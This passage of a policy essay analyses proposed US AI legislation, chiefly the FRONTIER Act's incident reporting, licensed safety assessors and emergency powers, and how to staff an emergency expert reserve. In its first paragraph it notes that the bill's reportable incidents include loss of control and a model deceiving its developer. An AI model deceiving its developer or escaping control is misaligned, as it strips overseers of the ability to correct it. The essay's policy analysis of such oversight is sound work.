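As introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. The definition covers stolen model weights, actual harm, loss of control and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It does not cover a dangerous ability that a developer finds in its own tests, so the Monday call would remain voluntary. Officials might learn of the ability from the risk summaries that large developers would submit about every three months, but only if it posed a catastrophic risk during the company's internal use of the model.

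The bill's sections on rulemaking and developers' reports contain no exemption from the PRA, FACA, or the hiring and ethics rules. The Under Secretary would write regulations through ordinary notice and comment. The bill also provides for expert panels to advise on licences for independent assessors, and FACA would probably apply to these panels unless another provision exempted them.

In an emergency, officials could save time by calling an assessor who already knew the developer's systems. The largest developers would have to hire such an assessor, a licensed organisation independent of the AI industry, to examine their safety practices continuously and report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. The requirement could take a year and a half or longer to start, because the Under Secretary would have to write the licensing rules first.

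Other provisions address problems that the five rules do not cause. The Commerce Department could issue emergency orders suspending a model's deployment, according to Whitford's *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (2026). Officials had no such power in June. Assessment reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. This exemption would make it easier to promise developers confidentiality.

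An earlier draft of the bill would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for CAISSI (then called CAISI), according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That is ten times the centre's present budget. But an authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later, so it would not fund an emergency response by itself.

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Either proposal could help in the example, because officials would have access to models before the warning. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and none of the three proposals is law.

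### Objections to standing exceptions

Agencies tend to stretch exceptions once they have them. The Institute warns that tying a power to an "emergency" encourages officials to interpret the word more and more broadly. Officials also could not use such a power to recruit people before a crisis. The Institute therefore suggests other limits, such as a maximum length of service or a requirement that the work concern national security.

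Expiry dates would force Congress to reconsider a power every few years, but the power could lapse while Congress was distracted, as most Defense Production Act powers did during the autumn 2025 shutdown. It would be safer to make the power permanent and have each use expire, perhaps after 60 days unless the Secretary gave Congress a written reason to continue.

Companies could also gain too much influence, because those with the best engineers would supply many of the reserve's members. Senator Chuck Grassley has reviewed the use of privately employed people in federal posts. The Institute replies that a crisis team would mostly do short technical jobs and not make policy. That argument is weaker in the example, where a technical result could determine whether a competitor may sell its newest model. Congress could bar company staff from recommending what to do about a rival's model and require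 the agency to report every appointment.

Later disclosure would help with both problems. Within 90 days of an emergency, the agency could publish the questions it asked, the experts it consulted, their employers and any waivers. By then the notice would no longer help a hacking group. Disclosure could not undo a decision based on biased advice, but officials might choose their experts more carefully if they knew the names would be published.

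Unused plans also decay, because experts change jobs, clearances lapse and people forget who has the authority to sign. The executive reserve and the Homeland Security Department's AI safety board are both examples.

The best protection is to use the arrangements in ordinary years. CAISI could send developers its approved questions once a year and convene the subcommittee to discuss the answers. This would take some of the developers' time, but officials would find mistakes in the process before an emergency and would start the 30 days with some idea of which companies were closest to a dangerous capability.
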